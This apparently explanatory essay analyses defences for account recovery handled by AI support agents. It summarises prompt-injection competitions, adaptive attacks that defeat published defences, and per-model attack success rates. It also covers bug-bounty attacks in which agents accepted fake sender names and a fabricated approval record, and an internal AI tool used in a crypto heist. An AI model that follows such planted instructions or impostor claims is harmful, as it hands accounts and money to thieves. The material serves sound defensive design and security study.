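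Ranking determines whose instructions take priority, but an impostor might not give any that conflict with the provider's. "I'm Ruth, and my old mailbox is closed" is a factual claim, and the model can accept it while still obeying the provider. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. This weakness matters a great deal in account recovery, where an impostor can falsely claim to be the account's owner.

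A written verification procedure gives the model more definite rules to follow. The provider might tell it to ask for a saved code, then for two facts about the account's history, and to refuse if either fact is wrong. But the model still interprets the procedure. If it accepts "sometime in spring" as the month when Ruth opened her account, no other program will reject the answer.

A second model can review what the first one reads or does. Anthropic does both in some products. Its "probes" check tool results for hidden instructions before the main model acts on them, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. For account recovery, a provider could show the reviewing model only the proposed change and the account record, so that it isn't exposed to a stranger's story that might persuade the agent.

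Finally, the agent can refer a request to a person. Human staff can be deceived too, but a referral gives the provider a second opinion and more time.

### The record in 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the largest public test of whether agents keep to their rules under attack. The security company Gray Swan ran the test as a competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked agents running on 22 leading models of the time in 44 simulated workplaces. Each workplace had an agent, tools, explicit policies and a forbidden result for participants to bring about. In one, a medical assistant had to avoid sharing patients' records with other people.

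Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per session was 12.7%. Direct attacks, in which the participant wrote to the agent as its user, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks, which hid instructions in material the agent read, succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions such as unauthorized purchases, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

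Every model broke its rules repeatedly on every kind of task. The organizers then collected 4,700 successful attacks into a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, including some that weren't in the competition. With one try per task, the models failed on 20% to 60% of tasks, and with ten tries most failed on nearly all of them. These rates are high partly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. They measure how well attacks carry over from one model to another, but they don't show how often a stranger would succeed with his own message.

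Common methods included text that posed as new instructions from the operator, as the model's own reasoning, or as an update to the session. Fake session updates are especially relevant to account support, because if a model learns from the conversation who has logged in, a customer can try to use one to pass as someone else.

Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks on language models. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested with a fixed set of old attacks or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using mathematical optimization, other language models and a contest with more than 500 people, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

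Two of the defences were prompts that reminded the model of its real task or marked which text to trust. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. A support agent's written procedure is also a prompt, so a provider that tests it only on known tricks could overestimate how well it works. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and set out to learn whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Someone who wants a single Instagram username may be less persistent, but the usernames stolen in 2026 were supposedly worth half a million dollars.

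### How models of late 2026 compare

The newer results are much better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in tests that OpenAI published on October 7, which means it failed against about 0.01% and 2.9%. In August, TechRepublic had reported failure rates of about 0.05% and 3.77% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tests were similar, the success rate of direct attacks fell by about four-fifths within about two months, while that of indirect attacks fell by only about a quarter.

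The failure rate for direct attacks is the best evidence for this view, and it is most relevant when a stranger types into a support chat. The rate is one in 10,000, far below any in the 2025 competition. But OpenAI defines a direct attack as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, so the rate doesn't cover an impostor who politely answers the agent's questions with lies.

Anthropic's tests concern indirect attacks. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one try and 1.0% with 15 tries. The earlier Fable 5 failed 0.6% and 6.5% of the time. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time with 15 tries. (Fable 5.1 has since had a successor, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed in November.)

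Other tests used attackers that had practised on earlier Claude models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The added safeguards are the probes and, for browsing, the classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
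|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Using a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

Fable 5.1 was responsible for few of these failures. When a filter for cybersecurity or biology risks is triggered, Anthropic's system hands the request to an older model. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, all the successful attacks came through that older model rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have removed the most aggressive attacks from that group, so this result could overstate the newer model's resistance. Either way, attackers can target the whole system, including the older model, and a support provider that switches to a cheaper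 model at busy times would have the same problem.

Anthropic considers the coding tests unusually favourable to the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try 200 times. It points out that real attackers don't know the system they are attacking, and they risk detection when they keep trying. This is less reassuring for a support agent that anyone can contact. Telegram users were reportedly discussing Meta's flaw for weeks before Meta discovered it.

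All of these tests measure whether a model breaks a rule or follows a planted instruction. Account recovery without credentials also depends on whether the model can tell Ruth from someone pretending to be her. To measure that, a provider would need to test the model with real owners and well-prepared impostors. It would have to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful resets, because a model that refused everyone would resist every attack in the table but never help an owner recover an account.

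### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose that each attempt to deceive a support agent succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent of each other. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, then 5,000 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
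| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% |

For illustration, the last column uses the failure rate of about 0.01% that OpenAI reported for direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol. Making the model ten times more reliable helps a lot, but an attacker would still have about a two-in-five chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a model that fails no more than about twice in a million attempts.

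Limiting attempts is easier. If the provider allows five recovery attempts on Ruth's account, an attacker who succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has only a 0.5% chance of taking it. This protects Ruth, but is much less effective against a thief who will accept any valuable username. With five attempts on each of 1,000 accounts, he again has 5,000 attempts and can expect about five successes. The provider would also need a limit across accounts, which a person who hasn't logged in can easily evade by coming back as someone new. A strict limit could also keep Ruth from recovering her own account, because a stranger could use up all five attempts just before she needed them.

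#### Attempts are not independent

Measured success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and in 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, those rates would have been about 38% and 99%.

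The likely reason is that a model resists some requests almost every time and complies with others quite easily, so an average hides the difference. VentureBeat reports an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded and 78.6% of attackers had got through by the 200th. With added safeguards, the last figure was still 57.1%. A provider should test its own agent on its own recovery procedure, because the model's average score elsewhere may greatly overstate or understate the agent's resistance there.

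Dependence can also help the attacker. Once he finds a message that works, he can reuse it on the next account, and his success rate rises above 0.1%. In the 2025 competition, a single template with a blank for the harmful request made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the tasks tested. The hackers on Telegram likewise shared one method for taking many Instagram accounts. The formula can give a rough idea of how long the first success might take, but it is little help in predicting how many accounts will follow.

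### De Ceukelaire's tests of live support agents

In August 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire described his attacks on customer-service agents at the DEF CON 34 security conference. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, in which firms pay outsiders to report security flaws. He earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends without using automated scanners. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, describe several kinds of identity check that failed:

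- **Email senders.** Some agents accepted the sender's name on a message as proof of who had written it. In other cases, the mail system verified one address while the agent looked up the account for another.
- **One-time codes.** A support agent limited the number of guesses at a code, but the limit applied to the way the customer had written the address. Another spelling of the same address brought more guesses.
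- **Phone lines.** Automated phone systems trusted the caller's number, which a caller can fake, or asked questions with short answers. De Ceukelaire took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number.
- **Account lookups.** Two programs interpreted the same address differently, so a customer who had proved his own identity received someone else's data.

Most of these failures would have happened even with a perfectly trained model. If the surrounding software identifies Ruth as the sender of a message, the agent has no reason to refuse what Ruth is entitled to. Heaton (2026) also notes in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that people can misuse even a chatbot with no prompt-injection problem if nothing verifies who is asking. These failures support the missing-check view more than this one.

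Some of the other flaws did involve the model's judgment. One agent accepted a fabricated record of an earlier conversation as approval for a $4,200 refund. Better training might have made it more suspicious, but software that kept its own record of approvals would have shown that the refund had not been approved.

Limiting guesses is a simple defense against repeated attacks, but it works only if the provider counts all attempts on the same account together. In De Ceukelaire's tests, an attacker could sometimes get around the limit by spelling an address differently or by moving from the chat to the phone line.

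The tests can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't say how many agents were tested or how many resisted. The bounties covered all the findings, including some unrelated to account recovery, but they do show that companies considered the flaws real enough to pay for.

### When a second reviewer helps

A reviewer helps most when it and the agent make different mistakes. Suppose an agent approves 2% of thieves and a reviewing model approves 5% of the thieves it sees. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of thieves get past both, but if every thief who deceives the agent also deceives the reviewer, 2% do. The second case is a real possibility when both models come from the same company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from one developer tended to share weaknesses, and that attacks that worked on more robust models usually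 worked on weaker ones too.

Even so, reviewing models have produced large improvements. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced successful attacks on a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. Results vary widely, however. In both coding tests of Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the stronger attacker, given 200 tries, still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

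A human reviewer's errors are more likely to differ from the agent's, as long as the reviewer has other information. A reviewer who phones the number Ruth registered two years ago learns something the agent couldn't learn from the chat, while one who reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve" mostly learns what the agent already believed. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show that an attacker can also manipulate what the reviewer sees. In their examples, the agent and the human read different versions of the same email, and a fabricated approval looked like a genuine message from a colleague in the reviewer's window. They conclude, "Human oversight isn't what makes systems inherently safer."

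Reviewers may also approve by habit, particularly when nearly every request is honest. Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 1,000 proposed resets, five of them from thieves. A reviewer who approves them all without reading is right 99.5% of the time, keeps the queue short, and rarely hears about the five mistakes. If an attentive reviewer catches 90% of thieves and a bored one catches 10%, an average of 0.5 thieves get past the first and 4.5 get past the second. At three minutes per request, careful review of all 1,000 takes 50 hours, so the provider also has a financial reason to tolerate quick approvals.

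Letting the agent refer only the requests it doubts would shorten the review queue, but a thief whose story convinced the agent would never be referred to a person. It is safer to base referral on facts the customer can't influence, such as a new address that isn't on record or an unusually valuable username. Heaton recommends a second check, ideally by a person, for every chatbot action that moves money, data or access. A large service may be able to follow that advice only if ordinary resets to an old address go through automatically and reviewers see the exceptions.

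A provider can check whether its reviewers are attentive by placing fake requests in the queue and counting how many they approve. It can use the same fakes to test the agent and the reviewing model, separately and together. If all three approve the same fakes, the three reviews give little more protection than one would.

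## The view that no insider should be able to override the user

On October 29, 2026, thieves emptied wallets belonging to Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and took about $6.3 billion. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, called it the biggest hack in the history of cryptocurrency. An exchange like Binance holds the cryptographic keys to its wallets. When a customer logs in and requests a withdrawal, the exchange's software signs the transfer. The thieves targeted this signing software instead of the customers.

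They needed about five months, according to Binance's own incident report, which Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarizes:

- **June.** An engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious search advert and installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a tool for adding software to a Mac. Binance noticed and replaced the computer and the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did.
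- **September.** Someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a recruitment site. During an interview, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer, and the assignment contained malware.
- **October 20.** From that computer, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one from June.
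- **October 29.** They logged on to one wallet engineer's computer, used credentials stolen from the other to deploy a program of their own, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP.

Nobody logs in as a customer in this account of the hack, so a customer with a passkey was no safer than one with a weak password. Both depended on Binance's promise to cover the losses. The AI tool was an insider in the sense used here because it acted with the company's authority, although it was not a support agent. Neither Muncaster nor Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, explains how it opened the two computers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal said that the tool was the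 only new element and said of the other steps, "None of it required a model".

The fourth view of the Instagram takeovers, which draws on cases like this, is that if the power to override users exists, someone will eventually gain use of it through deceit, bribery or an engineer's mistake. On this view, better checks and better models only delay this, so the provider should give up the power or split it so that nobody holds all of it.

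A hypothetical example shows why people who hold this view are not satisfied with careful hiring. Suppose 500 employees and programs can each override any user, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of falling under an attacker's control. If those risks are independent, the chance that an attacker gains control of at least one within a year is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting the number to five lowers that chance to about 1%, but attackers would then concentrate on those five, so the risk for each would probably be higher than 0.2%.

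### Separation of duty

Splitting a power between people is an old idea in accounting, and Clark and Wilson (1987) brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care more about preventing unauthorized changes to their records than about protecting secrets, which military security focused on at the time. An account's list of authenticators is one such record.

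Clark and Wilson use the example of a purchase. One employee authorizes the order, a second records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorizes the payment. An employee who did all four jobs could pay a friend's company for goods that never came. When four people share the jobs, the same fraud needs a conspiracy. The rule that a sensitive action needs two or more independent parties is called separation of duty. Clark and Wilson add that whoever certifies a procedure must not be able to run it, because otherwise one person could write a dishonest procedure and use it. They concede that employees can collude, and suggest picking the people for a task at random so that someone planning a fraud can't count on being paired with a friend.

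For account recovery, a provider could divide the work like this:

1. The support agent talks to the customer, collects evidence and opens a case. It has no tool that changes the account.
2. A second party, with its own way of reaching the owner, approves or refuses.
3. A small program changes the record only when it has both the case and the approval.
4. The engineers who maintain that program can neither open cases nor approve them.

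Instagram accounts with 2FA already had this kind of division, though Meta may not have thought of it that way. The support tool could reset a password but couldn't access the owner's phone, so the owner was the second party.

Binance's case suggests that dividing control between two people adds little protection if one intruder can reach both of their computers. Requiring a second engineer to approve each deployment near the wallets is the obvious fix for the "over-broad deployment permission" that Segal lists among the steps of the attack, but it might not have stopped the attackers. They were already inside two wallet engineers' computers, and if the second engineer had approved deployments by clicking a button on one of those computers, the attackers might have clicked it themselves.

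### Two approvals from one model

The same problem is worse when the approvers are programs. A provider that wants two approvals cheaply might run its model twice, once to handle the case and once to review it. If each copy wrongly approves 5% of fraudulent requests, both will approve 0.25% of them if their errors are independent, and 5% if their errors are identical.

Real pairs fall somewhere between. For two reviewers with the same error rate e, the chance that both are wrong about a request is

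e² + ρ · e(1 − e)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when one reviewer's mistake says nothing about the other's, and 1 when they always make mistakes together.

| Correlation ρ | Both copies approve a fraud |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the rate that a provider would expect from multiplying the two figures.

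Two copies of a model will probably make highly correlated decisions because they have the same training. If they read the same chat, a story that convinces one will usually convince the other. Models choose their words partly at random, so two copies may disagree about a borderline case, but a well-prepared impostor does not present a borderline case. Telling the second copy to be suspicious may help somewhat, but adding more copies helps very little. If 2% of attacks exploit something that every copy has learned wrongly, ten copies in a row will still approve at least 2% of attacks.

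Clark and Wilson's separation-of-duty rule should be applied more strictly to AI agents than to people. Two clerks have different habits, so an attacker has to deceive each of them separately. Two sessions of one model formally satisfy the rule, but a deception that works on one is likely to work on the other. The account's owner is the least likely to share the agent's mistake, because she knows whether she asked for a new address.

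### Delay, notice and veto

A provider can let the owner block a risky change without requiring her to approve it. When someone requests such a change, the provider records the request, notifies every old address and device, and waits. The change takes effect unless the owner cancels it within the waiting period.

Let d be the share of attacks in which the agent is deceived, and v the share of those that the owner cancels in time. The share of attacks that succeed is

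d(1 − v)

When d = 5% and v = 80%, 1% of attacks succeed. If the notices go only to the newly added address, the thief receives them instead of the owner, so the owner cancels none of the attacks and the full 5% succeed. The waiting period then delays honest customers without protecting anyone.

The length of the wait matters up to a point. Suppose 90% of owners still check at least one old address, and each day half of those who haven't yet seen the notice see it and cancel.

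| Waiting period | Attacks the owner cancels | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| 1 day | 45% | 2.8% |
| 3 days | 79% | 1.1% |
| 7 days | 89% | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 90% | 0.5% |

After a week, nearly all the remaining thefts are from owners whom no notice can reach, so waiting longer doesn't protect them. The owners of dormant accounts, such as the Obama White House account on Instagram, are probably in this group, and some of those accounts are valuable.

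Apple uses a version of this for customers who have forgotten their password and have no device that can help. Its account recovery process makes them wait several days or longer, sends notices that let the owner cancel, and stops automatically if someone signs in in the meantime. Google lets a change to a recovery phone or email address take effect at once, but for seven days it may still offer to send sign-in codes to the old one, which gives the owner a way to regain the account if a thief made the change.

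A veto creates problems of its own. If Ruth's former partner still has her old phone, he can cancel every attempt she makes to recover her account. Somebody then has to decide between two people who both say they are Ruth, and the provider is back to weighing stories. The provider also has to protect the delay itself. If a support agent can mark a case as urgent and skip the wait, an attacker will tell it that the case is urgent. (NIST's notice rules are a start, but they require a notice, not a wait.)

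#### Who may freeze an account

Taken literally, the view that no insider should override the user would also forbid some overrides that owners want. Meta made the holders of affected Instagram accounts authenticate again without asking whoever controlled those accounts at the time. Meta was right to do this, since in many cases that person was the thief. After the Binance theft, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by November 3, Constantin reports, or about 45% of the total. Freezing an asset requires somebody to be able to block a transfer even though the thief has the key.

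This seems to me the strongest objection to the view in its pure form, but a weaker form avoids it. A provider could let any single insider freeze an account immediately, but require a second party and a delay before anyone could hand it to a new person. Someone might still trick an agent into locking Ruth out for a few days, perhaps out of spite. That would be annoying, but the agent could not give her account to a stranger.

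### Phones whose maker cannot unlock them

Splitting or delaying a power leaves it with the provider in some form, while other designs remove it. Google described one such design for its Pixel 2 phone in 2018, and *Insider attack resistance* (Willden, 2018) explains the reasoning.

The phone encrypts the user's data and keeps the encryption keys in a separate security chip. Software on the chip, called firmware, checks the user's password, decrypts the data only if the password is correct, and limits how fast anyone can guess. Without that limit, a computer could try all one million possible six-digit PINs.

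An attacker with a stolen phone would want to replace the firmware with a version that doesn't limit guesses, or doesn't check them at all. The chip accepts only firmware that carries Google's digital signature, but some employees have access to the signing key. Device makers used to lock the key away and limit how many employees had access. Willden objects that those few can still be coerced or tricked, which endangers them as well as users' data.

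Google designed the chip so that a valid signature is not enough to install new password-checking firmware. Someone must also enter the user's current password. The installation can be forced without it, which is useful for refurbishing a returned phone, but this erases the secrets needed to decrypt the data. An insider who has the signing key and a stolen phone can therefore use them to destroy the data but not to read it. *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (2019), a set of conference slides, adds that the Pixel 2's chip deliberately had no function for backing up its secrets, so there was no second copy to steal.

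Willden concludes that the Pixel 2 showed it is possible to protect users "even against the most highly-privileged insiders". That's true of the attack he describes, on a lost or stolen phone whose owner doesn't cooperate, but it is less clear for a phone in daily use. An owner who routinely installs updates and types in her password would authorize a malicious update too, and a malicious operating system could read her data after she unlocked the phone, without changing the chip's firmware.

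The Pixel 2 is obsolete, since Google stopped updating it in 2020, but the recommendation that other manufacturers use its design outlived it. The 2019 slides quote Android's compatibility rules, which recommended the design and said it would "likely become a requirement in a future release". Manufacturers don't have to follow a recommendation, so someone buying an Android phone in 2026 would need to check that model's documents for the protection.

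### Recovery that the user holds

Apple has applied a similar principle to online storage. Normally it keeps keys to most of what a customer stores in iCloud, including backups and photos, so it can restore them for someone who has forgotten all their login details. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which the keys stay on the customer's own devices and Apple deletes its copies. At launch, the setting increased the number of data categories Apple could not read from 14 to 23. It did not cover email, contacts and calendars, because they have to work with other companies' systems.

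A stranger might deceive Apple's support staff, or an AI agent in the same job, into changing something in the account record, but they can't give him the photos. They also can't give the photos to Ruth if she loses all her devices, so Apple requires anyone who turns the setting on to arrange at least one of two recovery methods first.

A **recovery contact** is a friend or relative with an Apple device. Apple holds one part of the information needed for recovery, and the friend's device holds the other. Neither part is enough alone, as the simplest way of splitting a key shows. Suppose the key K is a string of bits, A is a random string of the same length, and B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two strings differ and 0 elsewhere. Apple could hold A and the friend B. Each string alone is random noise, but A ⊕ B gives back K. When Ruth is locked out, she calls her friend, who reads her a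 short code from the device and never sees her data.

This is an effective separation of duty because an attacker has to deceive both Apple and a friend who knows Ruth's voice, and a trick that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. The exception is an attacker who knows Ruth well, such as a former partner, who may also know the friend.

A **recovery key** is a 28-character code that the user keeps, for instance on paper. Creating one turns off Apple's ordinary recovery process. Of the options in this section, it comes closest to satisfying the view, because the user herself removes the provider's override. A user who loses both the key and her trusted devices can lose the account for good, and this risk to honest owners is the main argument against making such keys compulsory.

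A user has to choose all three, so a customer who has never opened these settings still relies on Apple's ordinary process. Not every customer has the choice. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the United Kingdom after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data, and the dispute was still open that autumn. Apple also writes the software on the phone that holds the keys. It gave up its stored copies of those keys, but a future software update could in principle send it new copies. Google's rule about firmware prevents one such method of bypassing the protections, for one chip.

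### What Ruth needs when the machine in between is untrustworthy

The designs so far have come from engineers solving particular problems, but a mathematical result also shows what any such design must contain. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) is about when a person can communicate securely with a distant server through a computer that an attacker controls. Its motivating examples are online banking and internet voting.

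The model has four participants: a human H, a server S, a trusted device D, and a dishonest computer P. The device could be a smart card with a reader, or a sheet of paper with codes on it. The human can remember things, compare them and make up random values, but can't do cryptography in her head. P can read and alter any message that passes through it, while links that avoid P are secure. The human has no direct link to the server. Let E be the set of direct links, and E⁺ the set of pairs joined by some path of links, including paths through P.

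For messages that the sender can choose freely, Basin and colleagues proved these conditions to be both necessary and sufficient:

| Goal | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Secure message from human to server | (H, D) ∈ E and (D, S) ∈ E⁺ | She can enter the message into her device, and the device can reach the server |
| Secure message from server to human | (D, H) ∈ E and (S, D) ∈ E⁺ | The device can show her a message, and the server can reach the device |
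| Authentic but possibly public message from human to server | (H, S) ∈ E⁺, a link between H and D in either direction, a link into D and a link out of D | Her message can reach the server, and the device can take part in checking it |

"Secure" here means both authentic and confidential. The last row matters most for account support, because a new email address doesn't have to be secret from the agent, but the agent must not be able to replace it.

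In this case, the support agent is P and the account system is S. Basin and colleagues give a protocol for a device that has a small screen and shares a secret key k with the server. Adapted to an address change, the protocol runs as follows.

1. Ruth types her new address, m, into the chat.
2. The agent passes m to her device.
3. The device displays m together with a code, h(k, m), which it computes from the address and the secret key.
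4. Ruth checks that the address on the screen is hers, and types the code into the chat.
5. The agent passes m and the code to the account system, which computes the code again and accepts the change if the two match.

If a hijacked agent substitutes a stranger's address at step 2, Ruth sees the wrong address on her device. If it does so at step 5, the code no longer matches. The agent can read everything but can't forge a change. An ordinary passkey login protects Ruth less, because her device signs a random challenge without showing her which change she is approving.

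The guarantee ensures that Ruth sent the message at some time, but it does not prevent an attacker from delivering an old message again. Unless the provider adds a counter or a time stamp, the agent could restore an address that she abandoned years ago and that someone else now controls.

#### When paper is enough

Ruth needs less equipment if she only has to choose among a few fixed messages. Basin and colleagues give the example of a voting system in which each voter receives a private sheet with a different random code for every candidate. The voter types one code into an untrusted computer. The computer can't determine which candidate the code stands for, and it can't substitute another candidate's code because it has never received the others.

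A provider could give Ruth a similar sheet when she opens her account, with one code for "freeze my account", one for "cancel the pending change" and one for "start recovery". A support agent could pass these codes on but couldn't turn one into another. It could still fail to pass them on. The theorems cover secrecy and authenticity but don't guarantee that a dishonest machine will deliver anything, so a veto sent only through the support chat is weak.

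#### With no device and no secret

Basin and colleagues prove that no protocol can give Ruth a secure channel to the server if she shares no secret with it and has no link to a trusted device in either direction. An owner who has lost her phone, saved codes and old mailbox is in roughly that position, so no conversation with a support agent, however capable, can guarantee her a secure channel.

The provider can still weigh the user's evidence and accept some mistakes. It can also let her visit a shop with her passport, which creates the direct link between human and server that the model excludes. This helps only if the provider ever knew her legal name.

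For this view, the result's most limiting assumption is that the server is honest. The theorems show how a provider can make a support agent harmless if the account system behind it is trusted. They do not protect against an engineer who can write to that system directly, or against intruders like those at Binance.

### Storage and usernames

Whether a provider can truly give up its override depends on what the user has entrusted to it. With encrypted storage, the user's key protects the files. If the provider rewrote Ruth's whole account record with a stranger's address and passkey, the stranger could download her files but not read them. Encryption doesn't prevent the provider from deleting her files or refusing to serve them, so she could still lose them.

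A username on a social network has no such key. The provider's database records which account owns "ruth", and the provider can always change that record. Even if Meta encrypted every private message on Instagram so that it could not read them, thieves could still steal and sell short usernames, which were what many of the attackers in 2026 wanted. Such a service can't get rid of its power to reassign usernames. It can only restrain that power by dividing it, delaying its use, notifying old addresses, and keeping a log that outsiders can inspect.

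An exchange is somewhere in the middle. It could leave the keys with its customers, who would then bear the risk of losing them, or it could require signatures from several separately controlled machines for each transfer. It is hard to add a long delay to wallets that pay out within seconds, but an exchange can keep little money in them and put the rest behind slower controls. Muncaster reports that Binance says it has rebuilt its wallet system, its internal AI tool and the tool's access controls.

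Some newer social networks have also tried to take control of usernames away from the provider. On Bluesky, a user can use a domain she owns as her username. Changing the record for her account's permanent identifier requires a signature from one of a ranked list of keys, and a higher-ranked key can reverse a change within 72 hours. A user who holds the top key can therefore veto changes without going through customer support, but most users leave the keys with the company. A domain name also depends on a database record at the company that registered it, which has its own customer support.

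## Are AI support agents easier to deceive than human staff?

Human support staff could override account protections long before AI systems could, and thieves have often talked them into doing so. After the Instagram takeovers, commentators disagreed about whether people would have done better than Meta's assistant. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human staff and as vulnerable to persuasion. The Next Web disagreed, writing that a human in the same job would have verified the caller's identity before changing an address, which would mean that Meta created the danger by automating the job.

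### Fifty calls to phone companies

In a SIM swap, a thief persuades a phone company to move Ruth's number to his SIM card so that he receives the codes texted to her. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) tested how easily callers could do this at five US carriers.

The Princeton University researchers invented ten customers and opened a prepaid account for each at every carrier. They used each phone for at least a week to build a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service, said their SIM card was working only on and off, and asked to switch to a new one.

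The pretend attacker knew only the victim's name and phone number. Like any stranger, he could also add credit to the victim's account with a refill card from a shop and trick the victim into phoning a number he knew. When staff asked for anything else, the assistants playing the attacker gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten.

| Carrier | Swaps granted, out of 10 | How the caller got through |
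|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Details of the last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), details of the last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Staff made the change without a passed check (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | Staff made the change without a passed check (3) |

Of the 50 calls, 39 (78%) succeeded. In 30 of them, the caller passed a check that the carrier accepted as proof of identity. The check didn't prove identity because an attacker could create the right answer himself, by putting $20 on Ruth's account and then giving the date and amount of her last payment.

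The other nine successes were due to human lapses. Tracfone and US Mobile required checks that the attacker could not pass, but some staff skipped them or went ahead after the attacker failed. Lee and colleagues infer that the carriers' software did not stop them. A program that applied each carrier's procedure exactly would have granted at most 30 swaps, fewer than the staff granted but still 60% of all attempts.

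Some staff also helped callers with the answers. One AT&T employee gave the month of the last payment, let the caller guess the day several times, and indicated whether each guess was getting closer. Callers who failed several checks could still authenticate by passing one.

The assistants did not plead, fake their caller ID or ask for a manager, so the researchers treat their result as a lower bound on what real attackers could achieve. But the result applies only to prepaid plans, which made up 21% of US wireless connections at the time. A much smaller trial with three ordinary monthly accounts suggested that checks on those may be stricter. According to Lee and colleagues, the acting head of the US telecoms regulator later cited the study as showing that four out of five SIM-swap attempts in the country succeed. The 50 test calls about prepaid accounts don't support so broad a claim.

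A SIM swap defeats login codes sent by text, and sometimes the password too. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that offered such codes. On 17 of them, a user could have an account that a SIM swap alone would open, because the site accepted the phone both as the second factor and for resetting the password.

### Asking websites to switch off a second factor

The tests in *We've Disabled MFA for You* were closer to account support on Instagram. Amft and colleagues opened their 71 accounts in August and September 2022 and waited a week before trying to get in without the second factor. If a site had no automatic procedure for this, they wrote to its support staff, claiming to have lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet.

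The researchers got back into 37 of the 71 accounts, or 52%. Six of these used an email code as the second factor, and the researchers still had access to their mailbox. Without those six, the rate is 31 of 65, or 48%.

Access to the mailbox was enough for 26 of the 37 accounts. Ten sites accepted knowledge about the account, such as when the user had opened it or where they normally logged in. Four restored access immediately, without asking any questions. Two business-oriented sites asked the account's owner to approve the request as an extra precaution, but the researchers were the only users on those accounts, so they approved their own requests.

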